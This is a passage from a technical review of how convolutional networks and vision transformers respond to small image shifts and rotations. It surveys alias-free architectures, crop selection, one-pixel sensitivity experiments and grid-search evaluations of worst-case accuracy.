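The alias-free convnet also needs an ideal low-pass filter before each stride, and a normalisation layer that divides the whole feature map by one number rather than a separate number for each position. Consistency stayed at about 97% until Michaeli and colleagues added the finer grid, then reached 100% for both whole-pixel and half-pixel cyclic shifts. Accuracy fell from 82.1% to 81.0%, and training took 418 hours instead of 84.

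Worst-case accuracy over a grid of half-pixel cyclic shifts was 73.7% for the ordinary network, 79.7% for the network with adaptive sampling and 81.0% for the alias-free network. The alias-free network's accuracy on unshifted images was also 81.0%, as it must be if these shifts never change its predictions.

The guarantee assumes that fractional shifts follow the sampling theorem's ideal interpolation. Michaeli and colleagues argue that this is realistic because a camera's lens blurs away all detail above a certain frequency before the sensor samples the image. But the camera's software then processes the samples in nonlinear ways, so shifts in real photos don't match the ideal exactly.

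### The Alias-Free ViT

Ordinary attention in a vision transformer compares every token with every other token and turns the results into weights with softmax, a nonlinear function. This breaks equivariance to fractional shifts. Michaeli and Soudry built their Alias-Free ViT on XCiT, a transformer whose cross-covariance attention compares channels instead of tokens. A channel is a feature map made up of the same entry from every token.

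Take a channel K from the layer's "keys" and a channel Q from its "queries", both computed from the same input. The layer multiplies them position by position and adds up the products. By Parseval's theorem, this sum can also be written in terms of the Fourier transforms K̂ and Q̂, which describe how much of each frequency ω the channels contain:

Σₙ K(n) Q(n) = (1/2π) ∫ K̂(ω) Q̂(ω)* dω

The asterisk marks the complex conjugate. A shift by s pixels multiplies both K̂(ω) and Q̂(ω) by the phase factor e^(iωs). Conjugating Q̂(ω) turns its factor into e^(−iωs), so the two factors multiply to 1 and the shift cancels, even if s is a fraction.

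For example, if both channels are the wave 1, 0, −1, 0, their products add up to 2. After a shift by half a pixel, the samples are 0.71, −0.71, −0.71 and 0.71, and their squares still add up to 2. Since the shift does not change these sums, the layer can apply any function to them, including softmax, and the results will not change either. The layer uses these results as weights to combine a third set of channels, the "values". The values move with the picture, so the output does too.

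The complete transformer is not exactly shift-invariant, because Michaeli and Soudry kept GELU when polynomial activations lowered accuracy too much. They put GELU between an upsampling step and a low-pass filter, which removes most but not all of the aliasing. They also dropped the position encodings. The table gives their ImageNet results for XCiT-Small under cyclic shifts. The whole-pixel worst case covers 169 shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction, and the half-pixel worst case covers 169 shifts of up to 3 pixels in half-pixel steps.

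| Version of XCiT-Small | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel | Consistency, half-pixel | Worst-case accuracy, whole-pixel | Worst-case accuracy, half-pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| Adaptive polyphase sampling | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

A random whole-pixel shift changes the baseline's predicted label less than 9% of the time, but choosing the worst of 169 shifts for each picture lowers its accuracy by 11 points. With adaptive sampling, accuracy and whole-pixel worst-case accuracy are equal, so the network classifies each picture either correctly or incorrectly at all 169 shifts.

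With adaptive sampling, two shifts that differ by whole pixels give the same output. The 169 shifts in half-pixel steps therefore fall into four classes, depending on whether the horizontal and vertical offsets are whole numbers, and four tests per picture would cover them all. Testing only whole-pixel shifts would miss failures in the 3.1% of pictures that are classified correctly at those shifts but incorrectly in at least one of the other three classes.

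The alias-free version does best on half-pixel shifts, but it took 487 hours to train on eight graphics cards, compared with 69 for the baseline and 98 with adaptive sampling. *UNet-AF* (2026) extends the alias-free approach to U-Nets, which produce images instead of labels.

### From cyclic shifts to a moving camera

All these guarantees are for cyclic shifts. Michaeli and colleagues note that such shifts occur in practice. A retinal scan has a uniform background, so moving the eye within the frame is equivalent to a cyclic shift, and a 360-degree camera on a car produces horizontal cyclic shifts when the car turns. But an ordinary camera produces crop shifts, and no network can guarantee the same answer for every crop shift because the object may leave the frame.

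Chaman and Dokmanić note that the new column of pixels matters even when the object stays fully in view, because each layer amplifies the small difference at the border.

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, measured how much of the alias-free convnet's stability remains under crop shifts. They took 1,000 ImageNet pictures whose main object was visible in every crop, and shifted each crop by up to one pixel in each direction. They checked both the label and the network's internal description of the picture, a list of numbers that other programs can use for other tasks. They used this description to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. Checking whether this nearest neighbour changes is a stricter test than checking the label, because the neighbour can change while the label stays the same.

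For the alias-free convnet, at least one of the one-pixel shifts changed the nearest neighbour for 10.2% of pictures and the label for 2.7%. For the smallest ordinary ConvNeXt, one-pixel shifts changed the nearest neighbour for 41% of pictures and the label for 10%. With shifts of up to 9 pixels, the alias-free convnet's figures rose to 45% and 12%. The design helps with real camera movements, but its exact guarantee does not hold for them.

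Michaeli and Soudry found the same pattern for their transformer. Under crop shifts of up to 6 pixels, it had higher worst-case accuracy than the baseline, the version with adaptive sampling and three other vision transformers, but its accuracy still fell as the shifts grew.

### Robust Inference by Crop Selection

Shifman and Weiss also proposed a method aimed directly at crop shifts, which works with any trained classifier. Given a picture of n by n pixels, their Robust Inference by Crop Selection proceeds as follows:

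1. It computes a score for every possible crop of k by k pixels, using only the pixels inside the crop.
2. It discards every crop that does not score higher than all eight of its neighbours.
3. It passes the highest-scoring remaining crop to the classifier and ignores the rest of the picture.

If the camera moves slightly, the crop that scored highest is usually still in the picture and still scores highest, so the classifier receives exactly the same pixels as before. The score does not have to indicate where the object is. One version multiplies the crop by a fixed grid of random numbers, adds up the products and takes the remainder after a division. Another uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to bright or dark blobs.

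The theorem comes from counting crop positions. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 − 140 + 1 = 85 possible positions per side for a crop of 140 by 140. If the camera can move by one pixel either way, all the shifted pictures together contain 87 positions per side, and 83 of these are present in every one of them. If the highest score is equally likely to be at any position, it falls in the shared area with probability (83/87)², or 91.0%. In general, for shifts of up to Δ pixels, the probability that some shift changes the output is at most

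1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

This guarantee applies to the average over many pictures and depends on the assumption about where the highest score falls. It also weakens quickly as shifts grow, with a guaranteed share of only 42% for shifts of up to 9 pixels.

In practice the method did better than the theorem guarantees, because a good classifier often gives the same answer for two different crops. Shifman and Weiss applied it to DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained on unlabelled pictures. With the Mexican hat filter, the share of pictures whose nearest neighbour stayed the same under every one-pixel crop shift rose from 62.4% to 95.1%. The share whose predicted label stayed the same rose from 93.5% to 98.8%. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%, because the classifier no longer receives the whole picture. The small ConvNeXt lost more accuracy, falling from 78.3% to 72.9%.

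The crop size determines the trade-off between accuracy and the strength of the guarantee. Standard practice already cuts a 224-pixel crop from a 256-pixel picture, so choosing that crop by its score should barely reduce accuracy. But the formula guarantees only 78% for one-pixel shifts, because the crop has just 33 possible positions per side.

The method can also cover cyclic shifts by allowing crops that wrap around the edges. Every cyclic shift of a picture contains the same set of wrapped crops, so the method always chooses the same crop. Consistency is therefore 100% for whole-pixel shifts, but the guarantee does not cover fractional shifts. DINOv2 reached 83.9% accuracy this way without retraining.

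### Uniform regions and correct answers

The designs differ in the range of shifts over which they guarantee the same result. Blurred pooling makes failures rarer but guarantees no such range. Adaptive polyphase sampling guarantees the same result at all whole-pixel cyclic shifts, but not between them, so a picture can pass at shifts of 0 and 1 and fail at 0.5. The alias-free convnet extends the guarantee to all cyclic shifts, including fractional ones, and the Alias-Free ViT comes within about half a percentage point of doing so on the shifts tested. Crop selection guarantees the same result over small crop shifts for most pictures, but not all.

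None of these guarantees covers a rotation of a few degrees, fog or sensor noise. Singh and colleagues review separate network designs that handle rotation by construction, some for a fixed set of angles and others for a continuous range.

One advantage of a built-in guarantee over invariance learned from examples is that it also holds for unfamiliar pictures. Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test pictures upside down, an orientation none of their networks had seen in training. Consistency under cyclic shifts fell from 97.8% to 84.9% for a ResNet-18 trained on shifted pictures, and from 98.2% to 89.2% for one with the wider blur. With adaptive sampling, it stayed at 100%.

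But a network can give the same wrong answer at every shift. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues give the extreme example of a network that always outputs zeros, which is perfectly shift-invariant but useless. The network with adaptive sampling was right on only 44.8% of the upside-down pictures, compared with 94.0% of the upright ones. It therefore mislabeled more than half of the upside-down pictures at every one of their 1,024 cyclic shifts.

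## Fixed-perturbation experiments: how often one pixel changes the prediction

Most commonly used networks aren't guaranteed to keep the same prediction when an image shifts, so only measurement can show how often a small shift changes it. Azulay and Weiss tested six pretrained networks on 1,000 images, changing each image by one pixel. The predicted label changed in about 5% to nearly 30% of cases, depending on the network and the kind of change.

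### Four kinds of one-pixel change

Three of the networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2) came from the software package Keras, and three (VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) from PyTorch. The pictures were a random sample from ImageNet's validation set. Azulay and Weiss made a nearly identical pair from each picture in four ways:

- For the moved crop, they cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it to 224 by 224 pixels, and made the second picture by moving the square one pixel diagonally.
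- For the black background, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it at random on a black canvas of 224 by 224 pixels, and then moved it by one pixel.
- For the inpainted background, they did the same but filled the empty canvas with weighted averages of nearby pixels from the photograph.
- For the resized picture, they left the photograph in place on the black canvas and enlarged it by one pixel, for example from 100 by 100 to 101 by 101.

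The experiments measured the share of pairs in which the top-1 label changed and the mean absolute change, which is the average amount by which the network's probability for its original top label rose or fell. The second measure shows whether labels changed only because two of them were almost tied. The table gives both measures for the moved crop and the black background.

| Network | Label changed, moved crop | Label changed, black background | Mean change in probability, moved crop | Mean change in probability, black background |
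|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% | 0.027 | 0.03 |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% | 0.038 | 0.06 |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% | 0.058 | 0.093 |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.086 |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% | 0.045 | 0.079 |

InceptionResNetV2 also changed its label for roughly 30% of the small pictures on a black background. In the worst case in the table, the probability of the top label changed by 9 percentage points on average, so near ties between labels can't explain all the label changes.

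With 1,000 pairs, a measured rate of 6% has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the three PyTorch networks' rates on moved crops are too close to tell apart. The two versions of ResNet50 can be told apart, because one changed its label more than twice as often as the other. Networks with the same architecture name can therefore differ in how sensitive they are. The trained weights, the exact placement of the strides and the preparation of the pictures may all matter.

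### An average, not a worst case

Azulay and Weiss set each change in advance instead of searching for a shift that would fool the network, as an adversarial attack does. Their rates are therefore averages over pictures and positions. The share of pictures whose predicted label changes under at least one of the possible shifts would be higher.

Shifman and Weiss measured both quantities in the closest repeat of the moved-crop test. For ResNet-50, a random shift of up to one pixel in each direction changed the label 5.5% of the time, close to the earlier figure for the PyTorch version, and 13.6% of the pictures changed label for at least one such shift. Most pictures therefore kept their label throughout, and the sensitive ones changed it at roughly two shifts in five on average. The two figures would be equal if the sensitive pictures changed label at every shift, and the second would be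 about 36% if all pictures were equally sensitive and the eight possible shifts acted independently.

The share of changed labels slightly overstates how often the classifier is right on one version of a picture and wrong on the other, because it can give two different wrong labels. The failure rate also varies across pictures, since the changes are concentrated in a minority of them.

Newer classifiers are more stable on average. In the same tests, a random one-pixel shift changed the predicted label 3.9% of the time for the smallest ConvNeXt, 2.1% for a large one and 2.4% for DINOv2. When Shifman and Weiss allowed shifts of up to 9 pixels, ResNet-50's average rate rose only from 5.5% to 8.4%, so most of the loss of consistency already appears within one pixel.

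Small networks can still be much less stable. Michaeli and Soudry also tested a nano version of XCiT under random whole-pixel cyclic shifts, which could exceed one pixel. Its predicted label changed 16.3% of the time, about twice as often as XCiT-Small's, and its accuracy was only 70.4%.

### Sensitivity by layer

If subsampling causes the changes, sensitivity should grow with depth, because the strides multiply from layer to layer. Azulay and Weiss tested this by keeping a trained network fixed and training separate readouts at various depths, each classifying ImageNet pictures from one layer's features alone. They then repeated the moved-crop test on each readout.

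Predictions read out from early layers changed less than 5% of the time after a one-pixel shift. Both this rate and the mean change in probability rose with depth. Similarly, when an object moved vertically, the early feature maps moved with it, but in the last layers of the two newer networks, some maps responded at one position of the object and not at all at another. VGG16's final maps were blurrier, and their total response stayed about the same in the example shown.

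This result fits the theory's prediction but doesn't isolate subsampling as the cause. Later layers are also more specialised to the training pictures than early ones, which could make them sensitive too.

### Photographs framed alike

Subsampling explains how a network's output can depend on pixel position, but not why training leaves that dependence in place. Standard ImageNet training uses augmentation, showing the network altered copies of each picture. These include random crops, so the network is equally likely to receive a picture and a copy shifted by one pixel. The network could learn smooth filters that avoid aliasing.

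Azulay and Weiss argue that training penalises errors only on the training pictures and their crops, so a network can reach zero error by being stable on those pictures alone. Photographers also tend to frame a given subject in the same way, so the training pictures tend to show it in similar positions and sizes. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all were close-ups with the dog's face in the centre. Across the whole dataset, they found strong biases in where objects appear and how large they are.

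In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured this bias again using the boxes annotators drew around the objects. In most ImageNet classes, the objects are near the centre, rarely in the corners, and fill about half of the picture on average.

If networks learn stability only for familiar framing, they should become less stable as the framing becomes less familiar. Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the photograph on the black canvas. When it nearly filled the canvas, a one-pixel change altered the label about 10% of the time. When it was about 100 pixels wide, the rate was about 30% for the newer networks. A weakness of this comparison is that one pixel is a larger fraction of the object when the photograph is smaller.

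A second test avoids that problem by using only ordinary crops. Azulay and Weiss measured how typical each test picture was by its average similarity to the ten most similar training pictures, comparing features from ResNet50's next-to-last layer. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical pictures, such as a close-up of a dog's face, but it changed the label nearly 30% of the time for the least typical, such as the same dog at a distance among other objects. This relationship was nearly the same for all three networks they compared.

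Typical pictures are also easier to classify. A network usually gives them one high score and many low ones, so its scores can change a lot without changing the label. Measuring the change in probability instead doesn't fully correct for this. With two labels, a small change in the difference between their scores changes the probability p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The same change in scores therefore has about 25 times less effect on the probability when the network is that confident. Azulay and Weiss tested confidence as a predictor, and it seemed to work less well than similarity to the training pictures. This suggests that familiarity has its own effect, though it may be smaller than the curve implies.

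Unfamiliar framing also lowers accuracy. Fatima and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet pictures, filled the holes with plausible background, and pasted the objects back at different sizes and places. With the object in the centre, a standard ResNet-50 was right 65.9% of the time when the object was 112 pixels wide and 38.6% when it was 56. Moving the object to the top right corner lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points at the larger size and by 6 at the smaller. Size therefore mattered much more than position. Stronger augmentation raised accuracy on these pictures but widened the gap between centre and corner for the small objects to almost 11 points.

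Other evidence suggests that learned invariance can extend further than the framing explanation implies. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) tested whether networks recognise new objects in places where they have not seen them before. Nearly all the designs it tested lacked this ability at first, but all could learn it, for example by training on ImageNet first. Later training on other material could destroy it. Recognising an object across a canvas is a coarser test than requiring the same label at every pixel position, so a network could pass it and still change its prediction after a one-pixel shift.

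### The objection that the test pictures are artificial

The highest rates come from small photographs on a black canvas, a format absent from the networks' training data. A critic could argue that the experiment measures the effect of this unfamiliar format more than the effect of a shift.

In reply, Azulay and Weiss distinguish two kinds of invariance. A fully translation-invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, including patterns unlike anything in its training set. A classifier that uses only a picture's power spectrum (how much of each spatial frequency it contains) is fully invariant, because the power spectrum does not depend on position. A partially invariant system gives the same output only for shifted copies of patterns that resemble its training data. The black-canvas results show that the networks are not fully invariant, though they may be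 partially invariant.

This answers the objection in principle, but someone deploying a classifier needs to know how it behaves on the pictures it will receive. The moved-crop rates of 5% to 14% are more informative for that purpose, because random crops were part of normal training. The result for atypical photographs is even more important, because it shows that the rate can approach 30% without any black canvas, just because the photographer stood further away.

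### Anti-aliasing, augmentation and removing the strides

Azulay and Weiss tried a remedy for each explanation. For aliasing, they tested three networks with Zhang's blurred pooling, and the improvement was fairly small. On a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time, and the rate reached 20% for the least typical crops.

To study the framing bias, they trained ResNet50 on the small CIFAR-10 images in three ways: without augmentation, with images shrunk and moved on a black background, and with images enlarged and cropped. Each kind of augmentation improved stability mainly within the range of sizes used in training. They saw no sign that the network had learned a general rule about shifts. This fits an earlier finding by Engstrom and colleagues that training on the black-background format helps with that format.

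Azulay and Weiss trained two small networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling strides and one without. Both reached about 80% accuracy, but the network without strides never changed its label under the tested shifts, even for pictures shrunk to sizes absent from its training. Strides let a network's output depend on position, and training suppresses that dependence only for pictures similar to those it was trained on. A network without strides doesn't have this dependence, so the framing of its training pictures doesn't affect how it responds to shifts.

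### Unbiased training scenes

Both explanations would be incomplete if a network with good protection against shifts, trained on pictures without any framing bias, still failed under small changes. Madan, Li and colleagues (2021) tested this with computer graphics in *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting*. They rendered 40 three-dimensional models from each of 11 categories under 1,000 conditions per model, giving 440,000 training pictures. They drew the camera's position, direction and rotation, and the lights' position and colour, evenly from the whole permitted range. Every object had the same plain material and the same background, so a network could not use either to identify the category.

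Even so, a ResNet-18 classified only 75% of new pictures of the same models correctly. The network with Zhang's blurring reached 82%, the one with Chaman and Dokmanić's adaptive sampling 80%, and a vision transformer 58%.

Madan and colleagues then searched for errors near correctly classified pictures. Their program generates a group of slightly different camera settings, renders a picture for each, and keeps the settings that most reduce the network's probability for the correct label. It then generates the next group from those settings. The search ends when the network makes an error or after 15 rounds. The table shows how often the search ended without finding an error.

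| Change | ResNet-18 | With blurring | With adaptive sampling | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift within the picture | 82% | 90% | 96% | 47% |
| Camera | 29% | 55% | 47% | 15% |
| Lighting | 67% | 80% | 76% | 46% |

For ResNet-18, the search over camera settings found an error for 71% of the pictures by changing the camera's position by less than 3.6%. The search over lighting found one for 33% by changing the light's position by less than 5%. These figures are not comparable with Azulay and Weiss's rates, because a search looks for the worst setting it can find. The network also got a quarter of randomly chosen scenes wrong, which made errors easier to find.

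The shift results support part of the earlier account. ResNet-18 made errors under shifts even though its training objects had appeared all over the frame, so such errors can occur without biased framing. Adaptive sampling removed most of them, as the theory of subsampling would predict. But that theory does not cover camera movement, which reveals new surfaces and changes the object's outline, or movement of the light source. Both shift-resistant designs did better than ResNet-18 on camera changes but still failed about half the time. Madan and colleagues conclude that unbiased data and shift-invariant designs are necessary but not sufficient.

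They also plotted where the errors occurred. Unlike people, who find objects harder to recognise upside down or from unusual angles, the networks made errors across camera positions, directions and rotations with no clear pattern. Assuming an equal failure rate may therefore describe these scenes reasonably well, even though the rate is not exactly uniform around most of the pictures. But the plots show only a few settings at a time, so they could miss a combination of settings that causes more errors.

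Researchers have found that newer models also do worse from some viewpoints. In a master's thesis using rendered objects, Leinberger (2026) reports that ResNet-50's performance drops sharply as the viewpoint changes. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 do much better, but both have trouble with objects seen from above. In *Not All Views Are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz and colleagues (2025) found that large pretrained vision models sometimes mistake an object for another with a similar shape from that angle. A tester who assumed that such models fail equally often at every viewpoint would underestimate the risk with an overhead camera.

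## Exhaustive grids: where errors lie among small rotations and translations

A grid search applies every combination of shift and angle from a fixed list to a picture and records which combinations the network gets wrong. The one-pixel tests measure how often a prediction flips, while a grid also shows which shifts and angles produce the errors. This matters to a tester who can check only a few settings.

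In *Manitest*, an early version of the idea, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) looked for the smallest combination of shift, rotation and change of size that alters the predicted label of each picture. Their program works outwards from the unchanged picture over a grid of settings and stops at the first one where the label changes. They tested small networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. One three-layer network classified 77% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, but for pictures of average stability or below, a hardly visible change altered the network's prediction. A two-layer network was almost as accurate, at 75%, but much smaller transformations changed its predictions.

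The program stops at the first error, so it measures the distance to the nearest failure but does not show what happens at greater distances. Engstrom and colleagues searched the whole region.

### The search problem

They allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's size in each direction. That is 3 pixels for MNIST (28 pixels wide) and CIFAR-10 (32 pixels wide), and 24 pixels for ImageNet images 299 pixels wide. Black pixels fill any area left empty by the rotation or shift.

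Let T(x; δu, δv, φ) be the transformed picture and y its correct label. The loss L is the number that training tries to reduce, and it is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The worst setting is the one that solves

max over δu, δv, φ of L(T(x; δu, δv, φ), y)

Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways of looking for it:

- Gradient search starts from a random setting, calculates in which direction the loss rises fastest, takes a small step that way and repeats this 200 times.
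- Worst of k draws k settings at random and keeps the one on which the network does worst.
- The full grid combines 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, which gives 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 transformations per picture. The angles are 2° apart.

The table gives the accuracy of networks with standard training. A picture counts as correct in the last column only if the network classifies it correctly at every point of the grid.

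| Pictures and transformations | Unchanged | One random setting | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shifts and rotations | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10, shifts and rotations | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet, shifts and rotations | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, shifts only | 76.0% | 73.2% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, rotations only | 76.0% | 67.9% | 45.0% |

Because the unchanged picture is one of the 775 grid points, the difference between the first and last columns is the share of pictures that the network gets right unchanged but wrong somewhere else on the grid. Exact uniformity fails for these pictures, which are 45% of the ImageNet pictures, 73% of the digits and 90% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. Average accuracy can be a poor measure of these failures, since a random rotation and translation lowers accuracy on the digits by only 5 points.

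Training a network to resist small changes in pixel values did not help. On the digits, a network trained this way scored 1.2% on the full grid, compared with 26.0% for an ordinarily trained network.

Later designs have the same weakness to varying degrees. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested 18 ImageNet classifiers under rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and size changes of up to 10%. Its program, GeoRobust, divides the range of settings into boxes, tests the middle of each, and keeps dividing the boxes that seem most likely to contain the worst setting. The accuracy of a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches fell from 81.4% to 41.2%, and that of a larger version fell from 83.4% to 49.2%. The most robust model, a large transformer called BEiT, fell from 85.6% to 65.6%. ResNet-34 kept only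 10.6% of its original 64.4%. Networks with more parameters generally did better, but none of the 18 came close to its accuracy on unchanged pictures.

### Why gradient search fails

Gradient search is the standard, reliable tool for finding tiny changes in pixel values that fool a network, but it works poorly for shifts and rotations. On ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy to 63.1%, about the same as a single random setting, while ten random tries lowered it to 47.8%. On CIFAR-10, gradient search left accuracy at 62.7%, slightly higher than a single random setting did, while ten random tries lowered it to 20.1%. Gradient search clearly beat a single random setting only on the digits, where it lowered accuracy to 79.8% compared with 94.2% for the random setting, but it still found fewer errors than ten random tries.

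Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the horizontal shift to find out why a gradient search misses errors. The surface has many local peaks, most of them low. Suppose the loss for one picture has peaks at −17°, 5° and 23°, with heights of 0.4, 2.1 and 0.3, and there are only two labels, so the network is wrong when the loss exceeds about 0.7. A search that starts at −25° climbs to the peak at −17° and stops there, because every small step leads downhill. It finds no error, although the network fails at 5°. For the digits, the surface has fewer peaks but large flat stretches, where the gradient gives the search no direction.

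Having only three parameters seems to make this worse, because a setting can easily be a peak in all three directions at once. An attack on the pixels of a 299 by 299 colour picture has about 268,000 directions, and at least one usually leads further up.

Testing only with gradient search could badly overestimate a network's reliability. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network to withstand shifts and rotations. Its accuracy was 89.9% when attacked with gradient search but 69.7% when attacked with the 775-point grid.

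The same problem has since appeared in aviation. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, tested a landing system that locates the four corners of a runway in a camera picture and calculates the aircraft's position from them. They rotated the pictures by up to 30° and counted a position error of more than 1,000 metres as a failure. Gradient search did no better than random sampling, and did worse when they also varied the contrast. GeoRobust found the most failures at every range of angles. With rotations of up to 10° and moderate changes in contrast, the median position error found by gradient search levelled off at about 500 metres, while the median found by GeoRobust exceeded 1,000 metres within two seconds of computing per picture.

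### Scattered error angles

For 50 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures, Engstrom and colleagues marked every rotation on the grid that led to a wrong label. The failing angles did not form one unbroken range (they were nonconvex), because the network was right at some angles between those where it failed.

Scattered errors matter because boundary value testing assumes that a network fails only beyond some angle in each direction. If that were true, passing at −30° and 30° would be good evidence that the network passes at every angle in between. With scattered errors, it can pass at both ends and still fail between them.

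Other networks show the same pattern. Yang and colleagues drew the same kind of plot for 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and found that the failing angles were more fragmented after some kinds of training than others. In *Tilt your Head*, Schmidt and Stober (2024) rotated and resized a picture of a taxi pasted onto a mountain landscape, and a vision transformer's label changed frequently.

The number of failing grid points also differs greatly between pictures. Most of the pictures that Engstrom and colleagues tested failed at only a few grid points, but a substantial minority failed at 20% or more. Among the digits that the network classified correctly when unchanged, about one in ten was in this minority. Ten random tries have an 89% chance of finding an error in a picture that fails at 20% of grid points, but only about a 10% chance if it fails at 1%.

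How much errors depend on angle also varies with the subject of the pictures. Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping*, rotated pictures through a full circle in steps of 1°. On photographs of birds, an ordinary network averaged 53.5% accuracy over all angles but classified only 8.1% of the pictures correctly at every angle. On HAM10000, a set of close-up pictures of skin lesions, the figures were 91.7% and 82.5%. Skin lesions have no natural upright position, so the training pictures already show them at many orientations. That is probably why whether the network classified a lesion correctly depended much less on the angle.

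### What a 2° grid can miss

Suppose a classifier gets a photograph of a tram wrong when it is rotated by −19° to −13°, 4.5° to 5.5°, or 20.5° to 23.5°. A tester who tries only −30°, 0° and 30° would find no errors, even though the classifier fails over 10 of the 60 degrees in that range.

A 2° grid does much better because it includes −18°, −16°, −14° and 22°, all of which fail. But it misses the narrow stretch of errors around 5°, because both 4° and 6° pass. If retraining removes the two wider stretches, the photograph passes at all 31 angles and the grid search counts it as correct in the worst case, although a turn of 5° still produces an error.

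Accuracy on a grid is only an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, because the classifier may still make errors between the grid points. Ruling out those errors requires a proof that covers every angle.

Yang and colleagues measured part of this gap. They tested several networks, all trained to withstand rotations, on the usual 775 points and then on a finer grid of 10 × 10 × 75 = 7,500 points. One network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.4% to 68.3%, so at least 2% of the test pictures must have been classified correctly at all 775 points but misclassified at one or more of the new ones. That is about 3% of the pictures that had passed the coarser test. On photographs of house numbers, the same training method gave a smaller drop, from 89.8% to 89.3%. They considered the losses minor and used the coarser grid for the rest of their work. That is reasonable for comparing training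 methods, but a safety engineer approving a network for a range of angles can't ignore the losses.

The shifts on the ImageNet grid are much further apart than the angles. Each direction has five equally spaced values between −24 and 24 pixels, so neighbouring values are 12 pixels apart. The resulting 25 shifts cover only 25 of the 1,024 possible alignments between a picture and the subsampling grid of a network with a total stride of 32. Wang and colleagues found evidence that a grid search can miss more damaging shifts in a separate test of ResNet-50, whose accuracy on unchanged pictures was 74%. With shifts alone, their own grid search lowered accuracy to 59%, while GeoRobust lowered it to 57%. With rotations alone, both methods lowered it to 58%.

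### Cropping, large angles and interpolation

Shifting or rotating a picture pushes part of it out of the frame, so the network may fail because information it needs is missing. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by adding a black border to each picture before transforming it, so that everything stayed in view. They also trained new networks on pictures with this border. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 31.4% to 15.4% on the full grid and from 60.4% to 28.0% for shifts alone. On CIFAR-10, keeping everything in view raised accuracy under shifts from 66.2% to 83.4%, so cropping explains many of those errors, but accuracy under rotations was still only 12.4%.

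Networks still fail without the black areas, which could themselves cause errors because ordinary photographs do not have them. On CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues also tried filling the gaps with a mirror image of the picture's edge. An ordinary network scored 5.4% on the full grid with mirrored edges and 8.1% with black ones. (Their main table gives 2.8% for black edges, and they do not explain the difference.) The kind of filling mattered for networks trained on transformed pictures. One trained only with black edges scored 59.9% with black edges and 40.6% with mirrored ones, so some of what it had learned about rotation applied only to pictures with black corners. Theau and Ducoffe also used mirrored edges, and their landing system still failed.

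A 30° rotation is arguably not small, and how realistic it is depends on the camera. According to Theau and Ducoffe, ordinary crosswinds and light turbulence tilt an aircraft by up to 5°, and airliners rarely bank by more than 30°. A camera bolted to a car would normally tilt much less. But the errors do not depend on large rotations, since shifts alone, of at most 8% of the picture's width in each direction, reduced ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 60.4%. The tables don't give a separate figure for rotations of only a few degrees, so a tester can't use them to work out how much of the damage would remain for a camera that never tilts further than that.

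The third objection is that rotating a picture requires interpolation, which blurs it slightly, so an error at 7° might be caused by the blur instead of the rotation. Interpolation can't explain the results for ImageNet shifts, because the grid moves those pictures by 12 or 24 whole pixels, which requires no interpolation. It probably does contribute to the errors for rotations.

Orbit mapping, a method from Gandikota and colleagues, gives an idea of how large that part might be. Before classifying a picture, their program measures how brightness changes along two circles around the picture's centre, then turns the picture so that the average direction of increase points upwards. If pictures were continuous, every rotated copy would end up in the same position, and the network would give the same answer for all of them. With real pixels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.1% on average over all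 angles and 68.6% in the worst case. The 15.5-point gap comes from the limits of pixels, including interpolation, lost corners and small errors in estimating the direction.

Physically rotating a camera captures a new image without the interpolation that simulated rotation uses. The exact angles at which a classifier fails may therefore differ between real and simulated rotations.

### Training on the worst of ten

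Training the network on randomly shifted and rotated pictures is the obvious remedy, and for the digits it raised accuracy on the full grid from 26.0% to 95.8%. On ImageNet it raised grid accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on unchanged pictures by 10 points.

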